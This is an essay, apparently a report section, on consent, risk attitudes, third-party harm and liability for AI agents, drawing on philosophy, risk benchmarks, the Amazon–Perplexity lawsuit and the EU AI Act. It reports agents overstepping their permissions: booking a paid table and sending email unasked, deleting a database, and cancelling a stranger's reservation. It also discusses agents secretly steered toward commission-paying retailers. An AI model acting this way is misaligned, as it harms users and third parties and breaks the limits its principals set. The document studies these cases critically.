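| Form of agreement | Information and understanding | Freedom to refuse | Scope | Power to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting terms of service | Poor, since the terms are long and general | All or nothing | Almost anything the product does | Close the account |
| Keeping a default | Possibly none | Good, if the user knows the setting exists | Whatever the provider chose | Change the setting |
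| Granting a standing permission | Depends on how the request describes it | Good, if narrower options exist | A type of action, often with no end date | Revoke it, if revocation works |
| Approving one action | Potentially the best | Good, if there is time to think | One action | Only until the action takes effect |

Accepting terms of service is the weakest evidence of informed consent. An owner who read every word might learn that the assistant can make mistakes, but not that the firm has a one-in-three chance each year of an irreversible one. The terms may still settle who pays for a mistake, but that doesn't show that the owner knowingly accepted the risk.

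Keeping a default may show only that the user never opened the settings, as with auto mode. A standing permission can come much closer to consent. *Delegation Rights*, a 2026 work on AI agents that act inside people's online accounts, says a good one requires that users know which agent they are authorising, what data it will see, how long its access lasts, what it may do and which actions need separate confirmation. Users should also be able to authorise one task without authorising another, so the owner could let the assistant pay suppliers but not change their bank details. A permission with no end date is weaker, because the provider may since have replaced the model the owner agreed to.

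Approving a single action could meet all five conditions, but users often approve without reading, and sometimes they have no time to read. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a set of three reports for Rethink Priorities, discusses a fatal accident in 2018. One of Uber's self-driving test cars had been in full control for 19 minutes when its sensors detected something ahead. It alerted the safety driver 0.2 seconds before it hit a pedestrian. American investigators found that the probable cause was that the driver was distracted by a phone, but their chair also criticised Uber's safety culture. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that developers of agents may similarly be tempted to avoid liability by asking users to approve a plan at the last second. They say approval counts as genuine endorsement only if the user can see the details and has enough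 attention to consider them.

Withdrawing consent can fail under any of the four. In *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, Vogel (2026) cites a report that a tester of the personal assistant Instinct received a summary of her inbox hours after disconnecting her account. Even when disconnection works, it may come too late. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that another agent may carry on as if the consent still held, and that other services may already have stored the user's data. Users should therefore learn before they agree which effects they won't be able to reverse.

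### Agreeing to a task

In another case that Vogel describes, the investor Jason Yeh asked Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, which left him with a $200 cancellation fee. A second investor, Katie Jacobs Stanton, said that Instinct had sent an email for her without asking. She called the email innocuous, so she may have lost nothing, but she hadn't agreed to it.

Such cases are hard to avoid because users describe a goal and the agent chooses the steps. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* notes that one broad request can set off a chain of smaller actions across several services and other agents. If consent to a task covered every step the agent took, Crane would have consented to the deletion of his database by giving the agent a routine job. But limiting consent to the steps a user had described would require users to list every step, which could be as much work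 as doing the task themselves.

The law has long dealt with a similar problem among people. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes an authoritative American summary of agency law on why control over an agent is always incomplete: "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands". People who hire someone to act for them gain that person's time and skill, but become vulnerable to choices they can't easily observe.

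An owner who knowingly accepts an occasional double payment hasn't also accepted the risk that the assistant will sign a two-year software contract, even if the contract would save money. One test is whether an honest description of the permission, written beforehand, would have mentioned this kind of act. Yeh asked the assistant to find a table, and booking one is a different kind of act because it commits him to a restaurant that can charge him. A provider could get around this test with a permission to "take any action needed", so the description must also be specific enough for the user to refuse part of it. *Delegation Rights* would require separate confirmation for several kinds of act, including irreversible transfers, changes to security settings, legally binding submissions and the deletion of important data. A list like this is easier to enforce than a goal, because software can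 block a type of action without working out what the user meant.

### Actual, tacit and hypothetical consent

Actual consent is something a person gives, by words or by an act they intend as agreement. In *Risk and Consent*, MacLean (1982) argues that consent is the most promising way to justify central decisions that impose risks on people, but that nobody can get actual consent from everyone when a decision affects large numbers. He describes three models of consent. Each can justify more than the one before but is also more controversial. The same trade-off applies to the weaker kinds of consent that a provider might rely on when a user hasn't agreed to an action.

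Tacit consent is agreement that people show by their conduct. In his 2006 chapter, MacLean gives the example of driving, which puts pedestrians at risk. He thinks some sort of tacit consent must justify that risk, but admits he doesn't know how the process works. With agents, the process can be clearer. If the user reads a weekly log of the receipts the assistant has filed, and could stop it at any time, leaving it running is a reasonable sign of agreement, but not if the user has never seen the log. Tacit consent can justify only more of what the user has already seen, so three months of filing receipts doesn't give the assistant permission to start issuing refunds.

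Hypothetical consent is what someone would have agreed to if asked. Doctors rely on something like it when they treat an unconscious patient. Suppose the firm's web address expires in an hour, renewal costs $15, and the owner is on a plane. The assistant has no permission to renew it, but the owner would surely say yes.

Two common objections to this kind of reasoning are that an imagined agreement isn't a real one, and that it may add nothing, because the reasons the owner would agree (the renewal is cheap and urgent) already seem to justify the renewal. The second objection is mostly right in this case. But if the owner had decided to close the website, renewal would waste $15, so the assistant still has to consider what this owner wants, not just what most owners would want. Hypothetical consent is therefore useful for cheap, urgent actions when nobody can reach the user. It couldn't justify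 the restaurant booking, because Instinct could have asked, and it can never override a refusal.

### Whose attitude to risk?

An owner can validly consent to a task without settling how much risk the assistant should take in carrying it out. Suppose two owners each ask their assistant to save money on a printer. One shop offers $500 off, today only. Another has a 50% chance of holding a clearance sale next week with $1,200 off, and otherwise will offer no discount. Waiting saves $600 on average, $100 more than buying now. A cautious owner would take the $500, while a bold one would wait.

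Many philosophers think a person can rationally choose either the option with the better average outcome or a safer one with a worse average. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (Thoma, 2022) illustrates this with a choice between two medical treatments. One is certain to shorten the patient's life by two years, and the other has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years. The average loss is smaller with the second, at 1.8 years, but a reasonable person might prefer the first.

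The philosopher Lara Buchak has a formula for such differences, which Thoma explains. It starts with the value of the worst outcome, then adds the improvement offered by a better one, multiplied by a weight r that depends on the probability p of getting it. If each dollar counts equally,

value of waiting = $0 + r(½) × $1,200.

For someone neutral about risk, r(½) is ½ and waiting is worth $600. A cautious owner might have r(p) = p², so r(½) is ¼ and waiting is worth only $300. A bold owner might have r(p) = √p, so waiting is worth about $849. Waiting beats the sure $500 whenever r(½) is above 500/1,200, or about 0.42.

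Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models of how an agent should treat risk. In the first, the agent represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk. In the second, the agent is a ready-made tool, and the developer fixes its attitude to risk or at least keeps it within limits.

| Assistant | Cautious owner | Bold owner |
|---|---|---|
| Representative, matched to its user | Takes the $500 | Waits |
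| Tool with a neutral setting | Waits | Waits |
| Tool with a cautious setting | Takes the $500 | Takes the $500 |

The neutral tool passes up a certain $500, so the cautious owner saves $100 more on average but has a 50% chance of saving nothing. The cautious tool takes the $500, so the bold owner saves $100 less on average than by waiting.

Suppose the neutral tool waits and the sale happens, leaving the cautious owner $1,200 better off. Thoma thinks whether the owner can still complain depends on what their caution is. If it is only a strategy for getting money, the owner got what they wanted in a different way. If the owner dislikes gambling with their money in itself, the tool did something they minded, whatever the result. Thoma finds the case for copying people's attitudes strong in the second situation but doubtful in the first. A shopper may always pick the left of two identical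 lettuces, but someone shopping for them needn't do the same. Some cautious people might even prefer a bolder person to act for them. The assistant can't tell these people apart by watching what they buy, so it would have to ask.

The number of choices also matters. Over 100 independent choices like this one, always taking the sure saving would bring in $50,000. Always waiting would bring in $60,000 on average, with only about a 4% chance of less than $50,000. Over ten choices, waiting would bring in less than the sure saving about 38% of the time. Clatterbuck and colleagues similarly argue that caution about a single bet can make less sense over a long series, and that agents may make such series common. An assistant that applied the owner's caution about one printer to all 100 choices could leave them with much less money than the policy they would have chosen for the whole series. The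 owner therefore needs to choose a policy after seeing both sets of figures. This argument doesn't apply to a loss that would close the firm, because there would be no later choices to make up for it.

### When the agent doesn't know

Buchak's rule is to follow a person's own attitude to risk if it is known, and otherwise to use the most cautious reasonable one. In her example, a carpool driver finds that the rear seat belts are broken. The driver needs everyone's permission to set off without working belts, but can fix them and be late without asking.

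Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the rule counts the harm of a loss but not the harm of missing a gain. A client whose adviser is too timid also loses a chance at more money. Their objection is stronger for the printer than for the carpool, because waiting can at worst leave the owner paying full price. A default could reasonably be more cautious about losing money the firm already has than about missing a discount.

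At a conference in July 2026, Buchak (2026) argued that taking risks for another person is closely connected to sharing benefits and burdens among people. Thoma discusses an earlier version of this idea, which treats the possible futures of the person bearing the risk like different people with competing claims. The owner who gets $1,200 and the owner who gets nothing would then count as two people, and concern for the worse-off one favours the sure $500. Thoma replies that this argument would seem to require caution even when the agent knows that its user is bold, so it needs a further reason to exempt that case.

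Models already have their own defaults for how much risk to take. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), nine models chose between a sure number of tokens, which were points with no set value, and a 50% chance of 20. Four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, made essentially the same choices for a human as for themselves. When choosing for a human, GPT-5.6 Sol valued the gamble at about 9.5 tokens, close to the gamble's average payoff of 10, while Claude Opus 5 valued it at about 8. If those figures carried over to the printer, GPT-5.6 Sol would value waiting at $570 and wait, while Opus 5 would value it at about $479 and take the $500. Two owners who gave the same instruction could get different results because their assistants ran on different models.

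Mikaelson and colleagues warn that models' answers about lotteries may not predict what they do as agents. If the answers do predict this, the risk-neutral models would suit only a minority of users. In experiments that Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, 56% to 81% of people were risk-averse and 13% to 29% were risk-neutral.

### What developers owe under each model

A developer that builds representatives has to find out its users' attitudes to risk, which is difficult. The same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets, and Clatterbuck and colleagues found that answers about hypothetical bets are a poor guide to real behaviour. They put more trust in people's descriptions of their general attitude to risk, but these are only precise enough to sort users into broad groups. The developer also has to stop the agent from copying a reckless user. A self-driving car, for example, shouldn't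 go 30 miles an hour over the speed limit because its owner likes to. Even if courts hold users responsible for agents that closely match them, Clatterbuck and colleagues think the developer keeps some moral responsibility because it built the agent.

With a ready-made tool, the developer chooses the agent's attitude to risk and so has to justify it. Clatterbuck and colleagues say it would be negligent to release such a tool without testing its performance, and reckless to release one whose known risks were unreasonable. They also want developers to publish track records, which for a travel assistant might include the share of flights missed and the average time spent in airports.

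They compare this to choosing a retirement fund. In one firm's illustration, based on past market returns, a conservative portfolio grew by 8.1% a year with a maximum loss of 14%, and an aggressive one grew by 10% a year with a maximum loss of 44%. An ordinary investor can understand those figures, and the menu doesn't include a portfolio made up entirely of stocks. For the same reason, a user may be better able to consent to a ready-made assistant than to a perfectly matched one. Thousands of people may have already used the cautious ready-made version, whereas an agent fitted to one person has no track record.

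Neither model is safe if the agent's goals differ from the user's. According to *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), standard theories of when to let an expert decide assume that the expert shares your values. An assistant might predict clearance sales better than its owner, but the owner should let it decide only if it is trying to save the firm money, not to steer the firm towards shops that pay the provider a commission. An assistant that copied the owner's attitude to risk could still do that.

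### Limits a user can raise

Suppose the bold owner wants to raise the assistant's daily payment cap from $500 to $5,000. The owner knows the firm's cash reserves and suppliers better than the provider does, and would bear the loss if the assistant overpaid. Adults can generally take larger risks than this with their own money. The provider also benefits from low caps, because they reduce its risk of complaints and lawsuits, so its claim to be protecting the owner deserves some suspicion. If the cap is too strict, the owner may switch to an assistant with no cap at all.

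These are good reasons to let users raise limits on their own losses, provided the change meets the conditions of consent. The owner should make the change personally, after seeing that the most the firm could lose between weekly checks would rise from $2,500 to $25,000. The higher cap could expire after a month, or when the provider changes the model, so that the owner has to decide again if the risk may have changed.

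A medical study can be too dangerous to approve even if people would volunteer for it. Ross and Athanassoulis, in *The Role of Research Ethics Committees in Making Decisions About Risk*, explain that these committees usually weigh a study's risks and benefits and also make sure that participants give informed consent. Weighing the risks and benefits is controversial, because liberals tend to think that informed adults should decide for themselves, while strong paternalists think the committee should protect them.

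Some fixed limits can be justified without paternalism. A user can't waive a limit that protects other people. Developers may also decline to take part in something they think reckless. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare them to a financial adviser, who can't stop a client from putting all their savings into cryptocurrency but doesn't have to help. This argument is weaker if one provider dominates the market, because its refusal then has much the same effect as a ban.

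Other limits protect consent itself. MacLean writes that democratic governments intervene to reinforce the conditions for consent when new technologies or differences in power threaten its effectiveness. One such limit is a rule that disconnecting an assistant must actually stop it. A user who waived this rule would lose the power to withdraw any other permission, and it is hard to think of a good reason to waive it.

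The difficult cases are those in which only the user could be harmed. Suppose someone wants an assistant to be able to delete the only copy of their photographs without a 48-hour delay. A delay they can't waive overrides their clear wish about their own property. But it protects them if the assistant misreads a request to tidy the folder, and it takes away little freedom, because they can still delete the photographs by hand. People who rely on an agent because a disability makes it hard to use a computer may not have that option. For them, a ban on deletion by agents could make it impossible to delete the photographs, whereas a delay means waiting two days.

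## Who can agree for the people an agent may harm?

The small firm's owner can't consent for the customers whose records the assistant handles, but requiring all of them to agree wouldn't work either. If 1,000 customers each independently had a 99% chance of saying yes, the chance that all of them would agree is about 1 in 23,000. Any one of them could block the assistant, or demand payment not to. Requiring everyone's consent would also forbid driving to work, since no driver has the consent of every pedestrian. But if nobody's consent matters, a user can put other people at risk for their own convenience, as the gym member did when their agent cancelled a stranger's booking. Philosophers have therefore looked for a condition, short of everyone's consent, that makes it permissible to put another person at risk.

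### One client's records, and a million

Suppose an accountant uses an agent to prepare tax returns, and each client has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year that the agent will expose their private records, perhaps by emailing them to the wrong person. An exposure costs the client $5,000 in fraud, time and worry, so the risk costs each client an average of 50 cents a year. The agent saves the accountant $20 per client. These figures are invented.

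An accountant with one client will probably never see an agent expose that client's records. A company that uses the same agent for a million clients should expect about 100 exposures a year, and if the exposures are independent, it will almost certainly have some every year. The company doesn't know whose records the agent will expose, but it knows the agent will expose somebody's. Yet each of its clients faces the same risk as the accountant's only client.

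A real accountant wouldn't know the 1 in 10,000 rate so exactly. Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out that known probabilities are found mostly in idealised examples with dice and coins. The large company could estimate the rate from its own records after a year or two, but the accountant with one client would have to trust the provider's figure.

### Paying whoever gets hurt

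In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick begins with strong individual rights and asks how small the risk of violating someone's rights must be before another person may impose it. He sees no principled way for the natural-rights tradition to draw that line. A ban on all risky acts would rule out most of ordinary life, so he considers allowing some of them if people compensate anyone they harm.

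He sees two weaknesses in compensation. If people could break a stranger's arm as long as they paid for it, everyone would live in fear, but attackers would compensate only the people whose arms they broke. Compensation also returns the victim to where they started, so the attacker keeps all the gain, whereas a person asked beforehand could have bargained for a share.

Few clients would worry much about a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $5,000, so fear gives little reason to ban the agent for one client. But the accountant, who saves $20, might not have $5,000 to compensate the client if the exposure happened. The large company can easily compensate its 100 exposed clients, which costs $500,000 a year out of savings of $20 million. By this test, the risk is easier to justify for a million clients than for one, at least until news of the exposures frightens the other 999,900, whom the company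 doesn't pay. Money is also a poor remedy for some exposures, because a neighbour who has read a client's private information will still know it after the client is paid.

Nozick adds that people who ban a risky activity for their own safety may owe something to those they stop. If a society forbids people with epilepsy to drive, it should help them pay to get around. This applies when the ban takes away a common activity that matters in daily life. Clients who got agents banned from tax work might owe help to a blind accountant who relied on one, but probably not to a company that lost only its $20 per client.

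### Is there a right not to be put at risk?

In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), Judith Jarvis Thomson doubts that people have a right against risk in addition to their right not to be harmed. In one of her examples, a man comes home and switches on his hall light, as he does every evening. Through a chain of events nobody could have predicted, this sends a flash of electricity into the house next door and burns his neighbour. Thomson thinks he has infringed the neighbour's claim not to be harmed, although he isn't at fault.

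If that is the only right involved, the accountant infringes it if the agent exposes the client's records, however careful the accountant was, and infringes no right of the client's in a year when nothing goes wrong. The accountant can't use this to decide in advance whether to use the agent. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* makes a similar objection to judging acts purely by what happens. If an engineer leaves a bridge unreinforced despite a 50% chance of collapse, and the bridge holds, the decision counts as right by that test.

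With a million clients, the company can predict that it will infringe about 100 claims a year. Thomson allows people to infringe a claim when doing so does enough good, but denies that small gains to many people add up to enough. On this view, saving a million clients $20 each would not justify one client losing $5,000 and their privacy. Taken strictly, the view would also make any large postal service impermissible, since it is sure to deliver some confidential letters to the wrong house.

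Thomson's view also leaves out a complaint the lucky client might reasonably make, that the accountant gambled with her records for $20. John Oberdiek, in *Towards a Right Against Risking* (2009), defends a right not to be put at risk, even if no harm results. But almost everything people do puts someone at a little risk, so anyone who accepts this right still needs to say when it can be overridden.

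### Prospects or outcomes?

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) asks what people could justify to each other. On this view, an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Scanlon compares individual complaints without adding them up, so a million clients who would each lose a $20 discount have no stronger complaint than one such client. The verdict on the agent depends heavily on whether a client's complaint is measured by the 50 cents she can expect to lose or by the $5,000 that somebody will lose.

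In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick argues for judging a risk by people's prospects beforehand (*ex ante*). He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of complete recovery and a 0.1% chance of death. About 1,000 children will die if doctors use the second vaccine, but Frick thinks the doctors can justify this choice to every child because it offers each one much better prospects.

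In *Contractualism and Aggregation* (1998), Sophia Reibetanz judges policies by their outcomes, or *ex post*. She argues that if we know a policy will harm someone, that person's complaint has its full weight even though we don't yet know who they are.

Suppose the $20 goes to clients as lower fees. Each client then gains $19.50 on average, so Frick's approach allows the agent whether it serves one client or a million. Reibetanz's approach compares a $5,000 loss with a $20 loss, which counts against using the agent for a million clients. It counts much less against the accountant with one client, because the accountant doesn't know that anyone will be harmed. But a million such accountants would together expose about 100 clients, as many as the company would.

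Shared faults lead to an odder result. Suppose the agent's only serious flaw has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of exposing all million clients at once. Each client's risk is unchanged, and the average is still 100 exposures a year. But the company will probably harm nobody, so it can no longer be sure that there will be a victim whose complaint must have full weight. Yet many people would fear this agent more than the other one.

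The approaches also disagree about precautions. Suppose an extra check on email addresses costs $1 per client and halves the number of exposures. It reduces each client's expected loss by only 25 cents, so a client who thought only about money and average results would rather keep the dollar. An approach that judges by outcomes would require the company to add the check, because it saves about 50 people $5,000 each and costs nobody more than $1.

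Scanlon's own 1998 discussion is closer to Reibetanz's. He thought a low probability of harm affected how much care people must take, but didn't make the victim's complaint smaller. He also thought a principle demanding more than reasonable precautions would restrict everyone too much. His view avoids banning the agent outright, but the company still has to work out which precautions are reasonable.

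Frick accepts a limit on judging a policy by people's prospects. Choosing a few people by lot for deadly medical experiments might improve everyone's life expectancy, but once someone has been chosen, nobody could justify the next step to that person. Frick therefore asks whether each step of a policy can be justified to each person at the time it is taken. When an email goes astray by accident, nobody takes a step knowing whom it will harm. But suppose the agent notices that a batch of 10,000 returns includes one client's records addressed to a stranger, and stopping the batch would make the others a day late. The company can no longer justify sending the batch by telling her that her risk is 1 in 10,000. It has to stop the batch or at least remove her file.

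This limit makes the size of a complaint depend on what the company knows. Suppose the company could buy software that predicts which 100 clients are in danger. If it buys the software, those clients have strong complaints. Otherwise, everyone's complaint stays at 50 cents, even though the same people lose their privacy. A company shouldn't be able to improve its moral position by choosing not to find out who is in danger, so anyone who judges by prospects must also hold that the company has a duty to investigate.

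### A fair exchange of risks

*Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (Hansson, 2003) starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, which other considerations can outweigh. On this view, others may expose a person to a risk if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but each gets to use the roads in return.

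Hansson's test depends on who gets the $20. If the accountant keeps all of it, the client bears an average loss of 50 cents and gets nothing in return, so the arrangement fails the test regardless of the number of clients. Frick's approach might allow it, since a ban would cost the accountant $20 and save the client an average of only 50 cents. If the accountant cuts the fee by $10, the client gains $9.50 on average, and the arrangement could pass Hansson's test too.

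Many people in an accounting company's files aren't its clients. A tax return might contain a former spouse's bank details or a tenant's address, and neither person gets a lower fee because the company uses an agent. The company could answer that they benefit when other firms use agents to handle their affairs. This may be true of the tenant, but if the "system" they benefit from can be as broad as the whole economy, almost any risk will seem to benefit everyone. The company would need to show that people like the tenant gain from letting agents handle private records, and that other firms protect the company's own clients equally well.

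Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, sorts people into three roles: those exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide about it. He then looks for troubling combinations of these roles. One person can have several. The accountant decides and benefits, a client who pays a lower fee is exposed and benefits, and the former spouse is only exposed.

| Approach | One client | A million clients |
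|---|---|---|
| Nozick: compensate those harmed | Allowed if the accountant can pay $5,000 | Easier to afford, but may spread fear |
| Thomson: a right not to be harmed | No right infringed unless an exposure happens | About 100 infringements a year, which small savings can't justify |
| Frick: judge by prospects | Allowed, since the expected loss is small | Allowed, unless the company knows who is in danger |
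| Reibetanz: judge by outcomes | Little objection, since harm is unlikely | Strong objection, since someone is sure to be harmed |
| Hansson: a fair system | Allowed if the client shares the benefit | The same, but people who aren't clients must benefit too |

Hansson's test fits this case best. Under it, a million acceptable risks don't add up to an unacceptable one just because a single company runs them all, and the accountant may not gamble freely with the client's records. But the test gives little guidance on how much care to take, so Scanlon's demand for reasonable precautions is a useful addition. Neither gives the former spouse any say in the decision.

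### Whose permission did Comet need?

An American lawsuit has tested a narrower form of the question, in which a user allows an agent to act on a website whose owner objects. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) explains that Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, includes an optional agent, the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon for its user. The Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

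Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products weren't allowed in its store, and it repeated this afterwards. The dispute centered on Perplexity's decision not to send websites a short piece of text showing when a user had switched on an agent. Amazon could have used that text to block the Assistant. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

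In March 2026 a district court sided with Amazon against Perplexity, finding strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". According to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, the order barred Perplexity from using agents in protected parts of Amazon's systems and required it to destroy data it had obtained that way. The court relied on an earlier case in which Power Ventures needed permission from both Facebook and its users. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order while it considered an appeal.

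On 4 August the Ninth Circuit vacated the order. The anti-hacking law punishes whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and Smith concluded that on these facts the shopper accesses Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. Since Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon, the court didn't have to decide whether the shopper's permission was enough. Smith also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary shoppers criminally liable for helping the Assistant to enter. FindLaw reports that on 18 August Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

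The ruling gives the user's choice some weight, but it doesn't show that a user may consent for everyone an agent affects. It concerned only a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial, and depended on the meaning of "access" in two computer laws. Smith wrote that the court was not creating a new legal regime for agents, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions on other grounds. The court considered Amazon's claim that the Assistant created security risks, but found the evidence weak. Only one of the risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Better evidence might change this part of the analysis.

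A different design might also change the result, because the court left open what would happen if Perplexity controlled the Assistant more closely. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, points out that many agents now run on their providers' computers instead of their users'. It would be strange if the same purchase became hacking because the software ran on a different computer. Wu would make authorisation depend on whom the agent is acting for. A provider whose agent follows the user's directions would inherit the user's authorisation, but would lose it by using the visit for its own purposes, such as collecting data for another product.

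Wu's rule deals well with disloyal providers, but a perfectly loyal agent can also harm third parties. The gym agent was acting for its user when it cancelled the stranger's reservation. The stranger is protected by the principle that users can pass on only the permission they have, and the gym member had no authority over anyone else's booking. Similarly, a client can let an accountant's agent read the client's bank statements but can't authorise it to publish a former spouse's.

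Smith wrote in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 21 September that Amazon had filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also begun to block Muse, an agent made by Meta, and told shoppers that unauthorised agents violated conditions the shoppers had agreed to. Both moves relied on contract law. Amazon said that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details, while Meta had said that Muse couldn't see people's passwords.

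### What could stand in for consent?

Notice is the easiest substitute for consent. The accountant could write to clients before tax season to say that an agent will prepare their returns, describe the risk and offer a return prepared by hand for $20 more. Clients who stay with the agent have come close to consenting. The letter is much less useful if it arrives after the agent has read the files, or if every accountant in town uses the same agent. Notice also can't reach everyone. The accountant may have no address for the former spouse, and a letter saying whose return mentions them could reveal something private.

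When an agent identifies itself, the sites it visits and the people it emails know they are dealing with an agent. A supplier who knows this can call the firm the agent acts for before acting on an odd request. But identification also makes agents easier to block for purely commercial reasons, which gives providers an incentive to hide them.

A right to refuse lets people opt out without letting any one of them block the agent for everyone else. If 2% of a tax preparation company's million clients tell it to keep its agent away from their files, the company can still use the agent for the other 980,000. But clients who say nothing are treated as having agreed, so the right protects only people who know about the agent and can easily object. A company could undermine it by hiding the opt-out form or charging $500 for a return prepared by hand.

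A website can refuse more effectively than a client can, since it has engineers and lawyers, but it may be partly protecting its own business. Amazon argued that agents create security risks and make shopping on its site worse, but it also sells its own agents. Wu notes that one of them, Buy for Me, makes purchases on other retailers' sites, and cites a report that some brands objected to appearing in it without their permission. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which joined a brief in the Perplexity case, warned that Amazon's reading of the law would threaten tools that journalists and researchers use to study online platforms. A platform with a complete veto could keep out people investigating it.

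The law professor Eric Goldman, in comments published in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), finds no easy answer. He warns that if websites use contracts to put up more barriers, people could unknowingly break their terms and face serious legal trouble. He also notes that Amazon had made its wishes clear and that site owners need to be able to keep out hostile visitors, and he asks why the law shouldn't support those owners. The answer may depend partly on what a site is protecting when it refuses an agent. A site has a good claim to stop an agent that overloads its servers or puts other customers' data at risk, but a weaker claim to stop a careful agent on the grounds that shoppers who use it see fewer recommendations.

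A representative can help people who are too numerous or too busy to answer for themselves. A trade union could negotiate over an agent that handles its members' payroll records, and a tenants' association could negotiate over one that handles tenants' addresses. The representative needs to owe a duty to the people exposed, understand the risk and be able to say no. It also shouldn't profit from the agent.

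The provider fails the last condition. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a shopping agent whose developer has secretly set it up to favour retailers who share their revenue. It also cites Christina Lee, who calls developers "shadow principals" because they keep influencing an agent that is supposed to serve someone else. A developer whose interests can compete with those of its own users is a poor choice to speak for strangers. Anyone would find it hard to supervise an agent on strangers' behalf. Kolt (2026) argues that monitoring and enforcement, which help to keep human agents honest, may not work well on AI agents that act very quickly and make decisions nobody can interpret.

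A public decision can cover people nobody can identify in advance. Legislators could require all agents that handle tax records to meet the same limit, after hearing from accountants, clients and people who appear in other people's files. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in 2026, would require consumer agents to act under documented, limited and revocable permission from their users, and to keep records of what they do. The records could help an injured stranger find out what happened. But as The Regulatory Review describes the bill, only the user gives permission, so this part of it wouldn't give the stranger a say.

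The same article describes a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors that agents for high-stakes settings should refuse illegal actions even when these would help their users. Such an agent would protect strangers from harms the law already forbids, but not from legal harms or from mistakes such as sending an email to the wrong address.

A vote is also weaker than consent, because it binds people who voted against the rule. Binding them is easier to defend when the risk is small, most people share the benefits and nobody has singled out the victims, and harder when the majority gets lower fees while a minority bears the risk. For example, frail clients who depend on relatives to read their post might be much slower to notice a fraud than the average voter.

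The accountant may not need anyone to agree on the former spouse's behalf. If the return doesn't require the spouse's bank details, the accountant can remove them before the agent opens the file.

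## Who sets the limits today, and who pays when they fail?

Article 9 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to reduce a system's dangers until the residual risk, which is the risk left after all the safeguards, is "judged to be acceptable". The test covers each hazard separately and the system as a whole. A provider must first design dangers out as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for those it can't remove, and then give deployers the information they need and, where appropriate, training.

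### Who does the judging?

Article 9 doesn't specify who judges whether the risk is acceptable. In practice the provider will, because it has to run the risk-management process and, for most high-risk uses, checks its own compliance. A national authority can investigate later and disagree. The provider must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", but the Act doesn't supply any numbers. One provider might allow an irreversible error in 1 of every 40,000 actions and another in 1 of every 4,000, and both could call the risk acceptable.

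Technical standards may not settle the matter either. EU law on medical devices uses almost the same words about residual risk, and manufacturers usually follow ISO 14971, a standard that requires each manufacturer to set its own criteria for acceptable risk and does not fix the level. That works fairly well for a device with years of clinical records, but an agent's provider may have only a few months of records for its current model.

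Nobody has to comply with Article 9 yet. According to National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems built into products such as medical devices and machinery have until August 2028. Cobalt's *Digital omnibus on AI*, a law firm's summary, says the dates were moved because the standards and official guidelines weren't ready.

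### Does the Act cover an ordinary assistant?

Even after those dates, Article 9 won't apply to most everyday agents, because they don't count as high-risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. The list also covers recruitment, but not sorting email or paying suppliers. The residual risk of the small firm's assistant would have to be acceptable under Article 9 if it ranked job applicants, but not if it only made payments from the firm's bank account.

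A general-purpose assistant can do both, so whether it counts as high-risk depends largely on what its provider says it is for. Under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, such a system is high-risk unless the provider excludes high-risk uses in all its materials, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the rest of the material shows that people could foreseeably use the system for those purposes.

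If the provider does exclude recruitment properly, but the firm's owner adapts the assistant to rank applicants anyway, the firm can legally become the provider, with the duty to judge the residual risk. Normally the original provider would have to help by sharing documents, known failures and access for testing. But Gardhouse and colleagues note that this duty disappears if the original provider had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A small firm could therefore have to vouch for a model it can't inspect, with no right to help from the company that built it. The applicants, who had no part in the owner's decision to ignore the exclusion, would depend on the firm's judgement.

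### What each company can't see

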